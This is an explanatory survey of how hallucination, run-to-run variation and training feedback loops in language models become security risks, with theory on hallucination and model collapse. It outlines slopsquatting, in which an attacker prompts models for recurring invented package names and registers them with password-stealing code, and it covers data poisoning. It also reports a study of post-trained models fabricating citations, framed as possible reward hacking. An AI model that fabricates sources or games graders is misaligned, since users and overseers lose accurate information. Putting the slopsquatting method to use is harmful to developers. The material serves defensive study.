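# Hallucination, unpredictability and data feedback loops as security threats in AI systems

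## Three weaknesses of generative AI and how they become security problems

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software trained on large collections of existing examples to produce new text, images, audio or computer code. Familiar forms include chatbots and coding assistants, most of which run on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These systems have three well-known weaknesses. They hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent output that is false or refers to something that does not exist. They are unpredictable, because their results differ from one occasion to the next and some of their behaviour surprises even their developers. They also create data feedback loops, in which a model's outputs, or users' reactions to them, become training data for a later model.

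Engineers mostly treat all three as problems of quality. A group of security and machine-learning researchers argued early on that they are also openings for attack. The group met for one day at Google on 27 June 2023, in a workshop that Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison co-organised, and Barrett, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, wrote up the discussion. They listed the three as "GenAI vulnerabilities", by which they meant unexpected or unwanted behaviours that an adversary may use to create new attacks. (A fourth item, lack of social awareness, concerned such things as a chatbot giving unsuitable dating advice to a 13-year-old.)

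### What the workshop claimed

The concern about hallucination was that people may rely on convincing text in a field they do not know. In the example given, a New York lawyer prepared a court filing with ChatGPT and cited six cases that did not exist. The example shows harm, but nobody attacked the lawyer. The only discussion of an attack was a brief remark that adversaries who trigger hallucinations often enough could erode trust in the models.

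The entry on data feedback loops makes three claims. First, as model output spreads online, the web becomes a worse source of training data, which could lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity when models are repeatedly trained on model output. Second, errors, bias and toxic content already in the models could grow. Third, data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves, becomes more feasible. The third claim has the weakest support. The studies behind it, as Barrett and colleagues describe them, showed that an attacker can poison web-scale datasets by tampering with a small percentage of the samples. That is a problem for anyone who trains on scraped text, whether people or models wrote it.

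The workshop used "unpredictability" to mean that researchers keep finding abilities that nobody designed into the models, and that an attacker can change a general-purpose model's task just by changing the wording. It warned that a model may give inconsistent answers to "What is 6+7?" and a request to judge whether 6+7 is 13. It also warned of "black swan events", threats that nobody has yet thought of.

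None of these entries contains a measurement, such as a rate of hallucination, a count of attacks or an estimate of how much model output had reached the web. The monograph acknowledges that its views lean towards those of the people in the room and that it is not meant as the final word. It lists concerns that well-informed people held in mid-2023 and leaves open the empirical question of whether those concerns were right.

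### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. No step checks whether the text is true. Barrett and colleagues reproduce an answer in which a model named a nonexistent work as the most cited in economics. The authors' names, the words in the title, the year and the journal were each likely to appear near discussion of famous economics papers.

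The picking has a setting, the temperature, which controls how often the model picks tokens other than the most probable one. If token *i* has score *s_i* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, so the model picks the most likely token more often. Raising it to 2 changes them to roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. At zero, the software always takes the top token. This removes the deliberate randomness from the answer, although other sources of variation can remain. It does not in itself make the answer more accurate. If the top token starts a false name, the model will produce that false name every time.

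The probabilities come from training, which happens in stages. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers collect text from the web, code repositories and public datasets, then remove duplicates and filter for quality. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns of language from this text. Developers then adapt the model by fine-tuning it on smaller, more targeted datasets, and often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers people prefer. A feedback loop can enter at any of these stages. Developers may pretrain on web text without noticing that a model wrote some of it, users' ratings may influence later training, and developers may deliberately add synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

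An agent is a language model connected to tools that turn its output into actions, such as running a command or downloading a file. A package registry is a public store from which people and programs install software components by name, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Almost anyone can publish a package there under any unused name, and being listed does not guarantee that a package is safe.

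### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

People use "unpredictability" for two different things. One is run-to-run variation, a difference in results between runs (single executions of a model or agent) that had the same input. The other is unforeseen behaviour, which the developers did not design and their tests did not reveal. Either can occur without the other. A model at temperature zero may give the same output every time and still do something nobody expected. A model can also phrase a correct answer in twenty ways without doing anything unforeseen.

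The workshop's entry is almost entirely about unforeseen behaviour. Its arithmetic example compares different wordings of one question and does not test what happens when someone sends the same wording twice.

Run-to-run variation matters for security mainly because it weakens testing. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of its runs, and the runs are independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the harmful behaviour (0.99 to the power 20). An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. Unforeseen behaviour is a harder problem, because repeating a test does not help if nobody thought to write the right one.

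### When an error becomes a security problem

Most hallucinations, such as a wrong date in a school essay, never become a security matter. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual distinction between AI security, which protects systems against unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and AI safety, which is about getting systems to behave reliably and in keeping with human values. An error starts as a safety problem and becomes a security problem if an outsider can foresee it or a program acts on it without a check.

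The hallucinations most useful to an attacker are the most repeatable ones, because the attacker can prepare for them. If a model tends to give the same false web address for a company's help desk, a fraudster can buy that address and wait for users to visit it. A false address that appears once in ten thousand answers and never again is not worth buying, but one that appears in every fifth answer to a common question is. A system can therefore be dangerous because it is too predictable, and in this case variation in its answers protects users.

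An unchecked action can cause harm without an attacker. The New York lawyer could have looked up the cases before filing. But an agent that gets a folder name wrong in a delete command destroys the files as thoroughly as an intruder would, and it may finish before anyone reads the log. The worst case combines the two conditions, which happens most naturally with software packages.

### One invented name, from answer to training data

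An invented name is a hallucinated identifier that a person or program may try to fetch, such as the name of a package, repository, web domain or skill (an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a task). For example, a developer might ask a coding assistant for a Python library that reads files from home weather stations, and the model might answer with a command to install "stormlog-reader", a name it has invented. If no package with that name exists when the developer runs the command, the registry returns an error and the developer loses only a minute or two.

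But other developers ask similar questions, and the model gives some of them the same name. An attacker asks the model the question a few hundred times, writes down the names that recur, and checks which of them are unregistered. He registers "stormlog-reader" and uploads a package that reads weather files but also copies passwords. Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a name that models tend to invent, so that anyone who follows the model's suggestion fetches the registrant's content. Once the package is registered, a program that checks only whether it exists no longer protects developers.

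The next developer pastes the command, or an agent runs it unprompted. Installation can immediately execute the package author's code with whatever access the developer or agent has. The project appears to work. Its owner uploads it to a public code host with "stormlog-reader" listed as a dependency, and somebody else publishes a tutorial, perhaps also written by a model, that recommends the package. Months later, a company collects both pages for pretraining. Its new model's training data now includes the name in ordinary, believable text, so the model may suggest it more often than the old one did. The name is also no longer strictly a hallucination, because the package exists.

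Researchers at the security company Vulcan Cyber described the idea behind the first part of this story three weeks before the workshop, in a blog post of 6 June 2023 that called it "AI package hallucination", as SC Media reported. The workshop's own entry on hallucinations does not mention packages. The last parts of the story are much more speculative, though one case hints at a real connection between training data and apparent inventions. TrendAI's *The Mirage of AI Programming* describes what first looked like a hallucinated package but on closer inspection pointed to unintended data poisoning.

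Each link raises its own question, and the chain fails if any one of them breaks.

| Link | What needs testing | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Why models produce false names, and how often | Theory of why language models invent facts; Experiments on invented packages, repositories and skills |
| Repeated | Whether a name returns across runs and across models | Experiments on invented packages, repositories and skills; Experiments on how much a system varies from run to run |
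| Registered | Whether strangers have claimed such names, and for what purpose | Registry and domain records of invented names in use |
| Installed | Whether people and agents fetch them, and whether checks stop it | Registry and domain records of invented names in use; Experiments on defences against invented names |
| Copied into public text | How much model output reaches the web | Model output found on the web and in later training |
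| Collected for training | What the text does to a later model, by accident or by an attacker's design | Theory of training on a model's own outputs; Experiments on repeated training with model output; Experiments on deliberate poisoning through feedback loops |

### How official documents classify the three

Standards bodies and lawmakers have since taken up most of the workshop's list, but under different headings. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to generative AI. The guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks. It gives hallucination its own heading, "confabulation", noting complaints that the everyday word attributes human characteristics to machines. Its definition is slightly wider than the usual one because it includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts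 the model's earlier output in the same context. A footnote suggests grouping confabulation with risks from malfunction, separate from misuse. Model collapse appears under bias and homogenisation, and data poisoning under information security, but unpredictability has no heading. NIST is now revising the parent framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

Sources disagree about how to classify hallucination. NIST, which calls it confabulation, describes it as a natural result of models approximating the statistics of their training data. Chen and colleagues count it as a data risk because noisy, incomplete or contaminated training data can cause it. Both can be true, but they point to different remedies. Cleaner data helps with contamination, but a model trained on it would still hallucinate because it approximates statistics.

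OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of software risks many developers use as a checklist. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its top ten for language-model applications on 3 August. Hallucination falls under "misinformation", which rose from ninth place to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* says the entry covers false output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. OWASP's entry in the previous edition, *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, already gave non-existent code libraries as an example. "Excessive agency", where an application gives a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third and is the closest entry to unforeseen behaviour. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10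 security risks for LLM applications* ranks data and model poisoning fifth, but the list has no entry for feedback loops that occur without an attacker.

These ranks reflect practitioners' judgement as well as recorded harm, and the two can differ widely. Prompt injection, in which an input changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, ranks first, although OWASP acknowledges that it would fall outside the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranks lower, even though OWASP places it among the top threats by number of incidents.

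The American research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. Two of its entries describe the first half of the weather-station story almost exactly. In *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, the adversary prompts models for packages, commands, web addresses, organisation names or e-mail addresses and looks for answers with no real-world source. MITRE adds that different models have produced the same hallucinations, so a name found with one model may also work against users of another. In *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, the adversary creates the hallucinated entity and waits for a victim to interact with it. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, labels this second technique "demonstrated" and marks the attached case study as an exercise, so the evidence recorded there is of researchers showing that it works. Another ATLAS entry,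 *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, covers a deliberate route into training data, where the adversary publicly releases a poisoned dataset.

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these provisions with the force of law, and it explicitly mentions feedback loops. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. That wording fits a hiring tool that keeps learning from its own past recommendations, but it does not obviously apply to a company that trains a new language model on web pages full of another company's output, which is the loop that worried the workshop's participants. The next paragraph of the article covers data poisoning as a cybersecurity issue. Neither duty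 applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Four kinds of evidence help show how these weaknesses become security problems. Theoretical work can prove that an error must occur under stated assumptions, which real systems may not meet. Experiments can measure how often the error occurs under conditions the researchers chose. Field observations, such as registry records and web crawls, show what people have actually done but seldom why. Incident reports establish that something went wrong at least once, but they don't cover problems that nobody noticed or disclosed.

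## Theory of why language models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that falsehoods in the training text only partly explain why models state falsehoods. They prove that a model trained on error-free text will still produce errors, under conditions that ordinary pretraining tends to meet. They separately argue that the tests developers use explain why later training has not removed the problem. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

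### From judging text to producing it

The proof compares generating text with deciding whether a given string of text is valid. Generating is at least as hard as deciding, because anyone with a good generator can use it as a classifier, by answering "valid" whenever the generator gives the string a high enough probability. If that classifier makes many mistakes, the generator must make many too.

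Let X be the set of plausible strings, which divides into valid strings V and errors E. The training text follows a distribution p that gives all its probability to V, which is the assumption of perfect training data. The base model, meaning the model after pretraining and before any further training, is a second distribution p̂. Its error rate is the probability it gives to errors:

err = p̂(E)

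Half the strings in the classifier's test come from p, and half are errors picked uniformly from E. The classifier calls a string x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error strings. Write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share of the test that it gets wrong. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| and A is the set of strings that the classifier calls valid.

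The factor of two comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting a false string. Each such string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second is rejecting valid strings because the model assigns them too low a probability. Suppose these strings make up 30% of real text. They account for 15% of the test, since only half the test is real text. The model's total probability for all strings with probabilities this low must also be about 30%, to within δ. Very little of that can go to valid strings, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

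Both terms that weaken the bound are usually small. If the question is someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so the first term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The other term, δ, measures calibration by comparing how often the model produces the strings it rates as likely with how often those strings occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

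In the extreme case, the model has no information about a person's birthday and the training text always answers such questions with a date. The classifier can then do no better than a coin toss, so err_iiv is 1/2 and the bound is about 99.5%. A model that picks a date at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time.

Besides missing facts, errors can come from a model being badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model processes tokens such as "EEP" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and correctly counted one. Other errors arise because some questions are too hard for any practical computer, such as decrypting a message without the key. Real training text also contains errors, which the proof assumes away and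 which can only raise the error rate. Of these sources, outsiders can most directly add to the errors in training text, through data poisoning.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is easier to use for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. For these, the error rate depends on the singleton rate, sr, the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples, N.

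Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Twenty million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. The other 80 million repeat the birthdays of 5 million better-known people, 16 times each. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%. The denominator matters here, since 80% of the *people* appear only once. (The paper's introduction puts it more loosely, as the share of birthday facts that appear once.)

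Alan Turing devised the statistical estimate behind this. If you draw repeatedly from a large collection, the share of draws that you have seen exactly once is roughly the probability that the next draw will be something new. In the example, about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text from the same source would concern people missing from the training data. About the same share of a calibrated model's output concerns such people, and the model can get their birthdays right only by luck.

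The theorem holds for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million statements, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated method whose error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%. It memorises every birthday it has seen, guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else, and says "I don't know" as often as the training text does. In this idealised setting, the singleton rate therefore determines the error rate quite closely. The bound is useful only with a lot of data, because the third term is about 90% with 10,000 statements.

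Large models rarely get famous people's birthdays wrong because those dates appear so often in training data. They make more errors on the many facts that few pages mention, and these rare facts also matter when models train on model output.

### Why tests reward guessing

The explanation so far covers only base models, which developers then train further, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that survive this training to how benchmarks score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that admits uncertainty will score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers compete on these scores.

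"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an unhelpful but honest answer could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a probability q of being right, its average score from answering is

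q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess that is right half the time then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so abstaining is better.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if right 50% of the time | Average score if right 80% of the time |
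|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of others that reward guessing. They add that giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

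The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points. It does not show how much of the hallucination in deployed models comes from developers trying to raise test scores, and the paper contains no experiment on this.

### What "inevitable" means

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no model can ever be free of hallucination. They use a diagonal argument, a technique introduced by Georg Cantor. They number all the models that a computer could run and all the possible questions, then define the correct answer to each question as different from the one given by the model with the same number. If model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, for example, the correct answer is "no". Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so further training can't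 prevent this. In a variant of the argument, every model is wrong infinitely many times.

Hallucination can be inevitable in this sense and still be rare. A model that errs only on questions number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only six in the first million questions. The proof also defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, and these answers need not relate to questions anyone would ask. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the construction and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", which the argument does not support. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) compares this limit to one on computers, which are useful even though there are infinitely many mathematical functions that none of them can compute.

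The diagonal argument covers every possible model but gives no error rate, while the singleton bound gives a rate, but only for calibrated models and only for facts that fit its assumptions.

### Whether a model could avoid hallucinating

Kalai and colleagues reject the word "inevitable" for hallucination. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could avoid hallucinating by answering only what those cover and saying "I don't know" to everything else. It would still fail the diagonal test, which counts any output other than the designated answer as wrong. Their bound doesn't rule out such a program because the program is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. Developers already give up some calibration. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

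Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine how much a model would have to give up to avoid hallucination, using a framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. Hallucination requires innovation, because the framework assumes that every training statement is true, so any false statement must be new. Innovation also leads to hallucination with high probability, assuming that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, and a model assigns 5% of its probability to new statements, on average nearly all of that 5% goes to falsehoods.

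On this account, poor calibration helps only if the model also stops saying new things. One of the bounds in the 2024 result weakened as the training data grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava also show that more data alone does not help a model that keeps saying new things.

The second assumption is the weak point. A model that has learned to add can correctly compute sums that are not in its training data, so its answers are far more likely to be true than random strings of digits. The claim that innovation and hallucination are nearly equivalent is convincing for birthdays, but much less so for facts that follow a pattern.

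Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, raise the more basic objection that incentives cannot be the root cause, because a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) only continues text and cannot detect when that text stops being factual. In their view, "I don't know" is just another sequence of tokens, which a model produces when its training text makes it likely. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. It prevented all false answers in their own earlier experiments.

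Part of the rebuttal is aimed at a position that Kalai and colleagues do not hold. The first half of their paper has nothing to do with incentives, and its bound applies to transformers and other architectures. The oracle experiments show that an external check can work where a suitable store of facts exists, but not that it is the only thing that can. The rebuttal's strongest claim, that a model contains no usable signal of its own uncertainty, conflicts with research cited by Kalai and colleagues that used models' internal activations to predict whether their answers were correct. That signal is imperfect, though, and better scoring cannot make a model abstain correctly on questions where it is missing.

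### An experiment on fake citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two explanations: missing knowledge and an incentive to answer. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. If a grader doesn't look up the reference, an answer with a fake one looks as well supported as an answer with a real one. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before running any model.

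The study used 900 questions, split evenly among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of them asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited works, and a third for works that do not exist. Twelve open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) answered each question under four different prompts. The models came from three families, each tested at four stages: the base model and three versions after successive steps of post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked these against databases, then used a language model that could search the web to check the doubtful ones. A real work cited with the wrong year counted as real, but a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated.

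Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, first for the original twelve models and then after Naboulsi added three more.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base (after the addition) | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
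| 11 post-trained (after the addition) | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The gap between the two changes is 47.8 points for twelve models and 41.5 for fifteen. Naboulsi corrected these figures after finding that the database check had accepted some false citations, and the uncorrected gaps are 33.5 and 28.9 points. Longer answers do not explain the effect, since about 45% of the post-trained models' answers contained fabrications when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, compared with 74% when it asked for citations.

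Only 5% of the answers from one of the base models contained any citation, so the low figures for base models don't show that they are more reliable. Qwen2.5-72B, the base model added later, behaved like a post-trained one, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

Naboulsi's test to separate the two explanations found no clear difference between obscure and well-known works. The reasoning was that a model which simply lacks the knowledge should treat obscure and non-existent works alike, since it can produce neither. If training had rewarded fabrication, fabrication should rise most steeply over the stages of post-training for obscure works, where a real answer exists but the model probably has not memorised it. Fabrication on obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but the odds rose about as steeply for well-known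 works. With twelve models, the ratio between the two slopes was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference. With fifteen models it was 0.93, slightly below 1 and opposite to the predicted direction. The twelve-model design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and the fifteen-model design had 83%.

This does not fit well with a simple guessing theory, under which training that rewards guesses should matter most where the model is least sure. The timing does not fit well either, because most of the rise had already happened after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and before the stages that train on preferences or rewards. Naboulsi acknowledges that obedience alone could explain the results, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two references when asked for two, whether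 or not it has them. An experiment that changed the reward during training could settle the matter, but this one did not change it.

Other results in the study do support parts of the incentive argument. Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, and it scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time. This fell to 52% among pairs with equal numbers of citations, so the grader's scores mostly reflected how many citations an answer had. A careless reward of this kind would favour the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi also trained a classifier on the internal activations of one 8-billion-parameter model, and it distinguished real from fabricated citations well on questions it had not seen (0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is evidence against the claim that the architecture carries no relevant signal, although a classifier trained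 on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the differences. In a hand-checked sample, the measuring process caught about 78% of the fabrications, and one person did all the hand-checking. The language model that judged citations also became more likely to call them fabricated partway through the work. All the models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

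### What an attacker can learn from the theory

The theory gives good reasons to expect language models to keep inventing package names. A software package mentioned on only one web page is much like a birthday that appears in only one obituary, and scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know of a suitable package" encourages a coding assistant to name one anyway.

But err measures only the total rate of errors, and an invented package name is worth registering to an attacker only if it recurs. An assistant that invents a package in 20% of its answers has the same error rate whether it spreads its inventions over 10,000 names or gives the same name every time, so the theorems do not distinguish between the two cases.

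Birthdays are a poor guide to how often models repeat the same false answer. The method that nearly matches the bound guesses evenly among dates, and that pattern is the least useful to an attacker. DeepSeek-V3 behaved somewhat like this when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Package names are less arbitrary because people build them from words that describe what the package does. A model that builds names the same way can produce the same false name repeatedly. Experiments on invented names are needed to measure how often this happens.

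Repetition also makes it harder to get models to abstain when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers can detect some hallucinations by looking for inconsistent answers to related questions. This check would miss a false name that a model gives every time.

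## Theory of training on a model's own outputs

A model trained on another model's output picks up that model's errors and adds some of its own. Theorists have asked whether these errors accumulate over many rounds of training a model, producing output and training again on that output. The answer depends mainly on what happens to the older data. The exact results are for models far simpler than a language model, but they show where the losses come from.

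### Copying a bell curve

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, analysed a loop that repeatedly fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to data. The loop starts with real measurements. Each round calculates the mean and variance of the current data, then replaces the data with the same number of new samples drawn from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

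Suppose the current curve has mean μ and variance σ², and n samples x_i from it have the average x̄. Then

Σ(x_i − μ)² = Σ(x_i − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

On average the left side equals nσ². The last term averages σ², because the average of n samples has a variance of σ²/n. That leaves (n − 1)σ² for the middle term. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, meaning the value that makes the observed samples most probable, divides the middle term by n. Its expected value is therefore

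E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²

The samples are slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the curve fitted to them is, on average, slightly too narrow. The next round draws its samples from that curve. With 100 samples a round, the expected variance falls by 1% each round, to about 37% of its starting value after 100 rounds (0.99^100).

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, and Shumailov and colleagues use that version in their theorem. The variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) describes each round as multiplying the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. Repeated multiplication by such factors shrinks the variance over time, since a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. If you repeated the 100-round experiment many times, the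 average final variance would equal the original, but the median would be only about 36% of it. The average would be higher than the median because the variance would grow a lot in a few repetitions.

Each round also shifts the mean by a random amount, and nothing corrects these shifts. After 100 rounds of 100 samples with the unbiased estimate, the mean has typically moved by about one original standard deviation. The loop ends with a very narrow curve centered away from the original mean.

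Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of samples in each round. With a million samples a round, the typical variance falls by about one part in a million each time, so a large drop would take on the order of a million successive models, far more than anyone will train.

Larger samples do not cure everything, though. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, or the training procedure may have a bias of its own. Their proofs also assume that each round uses only the newest model's output. (The article first printed the wrong symbols for this assumption, which the *Author Correction* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) put right.)

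### Why rare facts disappear first

Text is better modeled as a list of separate items, such as words or facts, each with its own probability, than as a bell curve. An item with a probability below 1/n is expected to appear less than once in the next n samples. If it doesn't appear in them at all, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in those samples cannot produce it again. Common items also become more or less frequent by chance, but their frequency has to fall much further before they disappear.

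Suresh and colleagues calculated how long an item lasts. If it appears λ times in the original text, the probability that it is still present after k rounds is at least

1 − exp(−λ · g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k)

For rare items, the true probability is very close to this. The number g_k lies between 1/k and 3/k, so an item's expected lifetime grows roughly in proportion to its original count.

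| Copies in the original text | Still present after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | 86% |

If the loop runs forever, the distribution shrinks to a single item. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare items "early model collapse". In "late model collapse", the output barely resembles the original data and usually has much less variety. The early stage is more relevant to language models because it can begin in the first round.

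A real language model gives every token some probability, so it can still produce a lost fact, though it would produce an arbitrary one, such as a birthday, only by luck.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers usually keep their old training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. They used linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly, to compare what happens when the data is replaced each round and when it accumulates.

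The true rule multiplies each of d features by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and adds random noise with variance σ². The first model learns the weights from T real examples. In each later round, the latest model relabels the same T inputs with fresh noise, and a new model learns from those labels.

Write ŵ_n for the weights learned in round n, and e_n for the error that the noise in round n would cause if the model learned from that round's labels alone. If each round replaces the old labels, the new model starts from the old one's weights and adds a full new error:

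ŵ_n = ŵ_(n−1) + e_n

If the labels accumulate, the new model's weights are the average of the weights that each round's labels would give separately. The first n − 1 rounds average to ŵ_(n−1), so the newest labels count for only 1/n of the total:

ŵ_n = ŵ_(n−1) + e_n / n

The errors from different rounds are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up. For features that are independent and have unit variance, the expected squared size of each e_n is σ²d/(T − d − 1). The test error, the expected squared gap between the model's prediction and the noise-free answer, is therefore

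replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error is never more than about 64% higher than the first model's, however many rounds follow.

With 1,000 samples a round, 100 features and unit noise, the first factor is 100/899, or about 0.111. This is the error of the model trained on real data, and that model is round 1 in the table. The table also includes an intermediate case that Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss, in which each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated data would have been.

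| What happens to the data | Multiplier after n rounds | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced, same size | n | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| Replaced, growing size | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Accumulated | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The intermediate case shows that the larger dataset explains much, but not all, of the advantage of accumulation. Without the old data, the error still grows without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of n.

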